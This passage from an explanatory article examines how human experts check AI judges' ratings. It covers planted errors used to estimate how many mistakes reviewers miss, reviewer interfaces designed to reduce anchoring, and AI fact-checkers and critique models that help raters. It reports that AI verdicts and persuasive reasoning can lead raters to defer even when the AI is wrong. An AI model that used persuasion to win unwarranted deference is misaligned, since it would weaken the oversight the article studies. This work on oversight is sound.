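In principle, planted errors could also correct the judge's apparent error rate. If the doctors find real errors in 10% of ratings but catch only 10 of 20 planted ones, they are probably missing half of the real errors too:

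$$\text{estimated error rate} = \frac{\text{apparent error rate}}{\text{share of planted errors caught}} = \frac{10\%}{0.5} = 20\%$$

But twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If the experts catch 10 of them, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%, which puts the judge's error rate between 14% and 37%.

The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are so obvious that the doctors catch 90% of them, the corrected estimate is only 11%. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes the same difficulty with planting errors in physics papers. A simple consistency check can find a flipped sign without any understanding of the physics. If another AI model writes subtler errors, someone must check that they really are errors.

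The hospital could instead reuse the judge's past mistakes that doctors found in blind review. Those would be realistic, but they would still leave out any mistake too subtle for the doctors to find.

### Changing what the reviewer does

Another idea is to make reviewers choose a label themselves instead of clicking "approve". *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing AI applications in Singapore's public sector. Its reviewers see an AI judge's label and the passages the judge highlighted, then select their own label from the rubric. The team intended this to reduce over-reliance on the judge, but the three-week pilot didn't measure whether it did.

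That may not be enough. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, many participants saw the suggestions only as text and had to select every label themselves, yet they still adopted most of the suggestions. Anchoring could also affect which judges' scores KALEIDOSCOPE accepts, because the scores must match the human labels closely enough. An unreliable judge would be more likely to qualify if reviewers had copied its mistakes, or those of a similar judge.

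*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes a larger change, in which experts decide what matters and the AI only checks whether each output contains it. An expert reads some outputs, highlights important passages or writes notes, and marks each point as essential, desirable or something to avoid. The AI may tidy the wording but can't add points. It then shows which outputs match each point, so the expert can revise any wording that is too broad or too narrow.

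For the chest-pain question, a doctor might write "tells the patient to call an ambulance" as an essential point. The judge would then check the answer for that advice instead of rating its overall quality. Because the doctor writes this point before seeing any verdict, no verdict can anchor the doctor's choice of it.

The tool is a prototype, and Dietz reports no measurements of whether it improves ratings. Experts can also forget to list a point, especially if none of the outputs they read mentions it. Matching outputs to criteria also introduces errors. In the Zanzibar study, the judge that the team chose marked almost a third of unmet criteria as met.

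### Using AI to help the reviewer

If an answer is too long or difficult for experts to check unaided, an AI assistant could look for mistakes or find evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes giving human raters critiques written by AI. It also warns that persuasive explanations could lead raters to always defer to the assistant.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a second Google DeepMind team (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how the kind of help raters get affects them. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, using careful human ratings as the correct answers. They accepted the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to crowdworkers. On those 280, the crowdworkers' majority verdict was right 71% of the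 time, compared with 61% for the AI's.

The researchers then compared nine kinds of help on the doubtful sentences. Only showing the search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly raised accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised the crowdworkers' accuracy from 71% to 79%, and when it was wrong, they did about as well as without help.

Showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, people were significantly less accurate than unaided raters, even though the display included several warnings that the information could be misleading. Overall, there was no clear gain. Warnings may still help in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task.

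| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with doubtful sentences sent to unaided crowdworkers | 89.3% |
| The same, with evidence shown to the crowdworkers | 91.3% |
| The same, without evidence, after more practice | 90.3% |

Some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice, because many of the crowdworkers who saw the evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. In the last round, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and the fullest display, which included the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy. Doctors who know their subject well may likewise gain little from help that would benefit a beginner, although nobody in this study was an expert fact-checker.

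Critiques also have a mixed record. Jain and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' outputs, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

A critique also draws experts' attention to whatever it mentions. DeepSeek's mathematicians saw the judge's analyses with each proof, so they may have been less likely to notice a fault that none of the analyses mentioned. A team could check for this by having other experts rate some of the same outputs without seeing the critiques, then comparing the faults each group finds.
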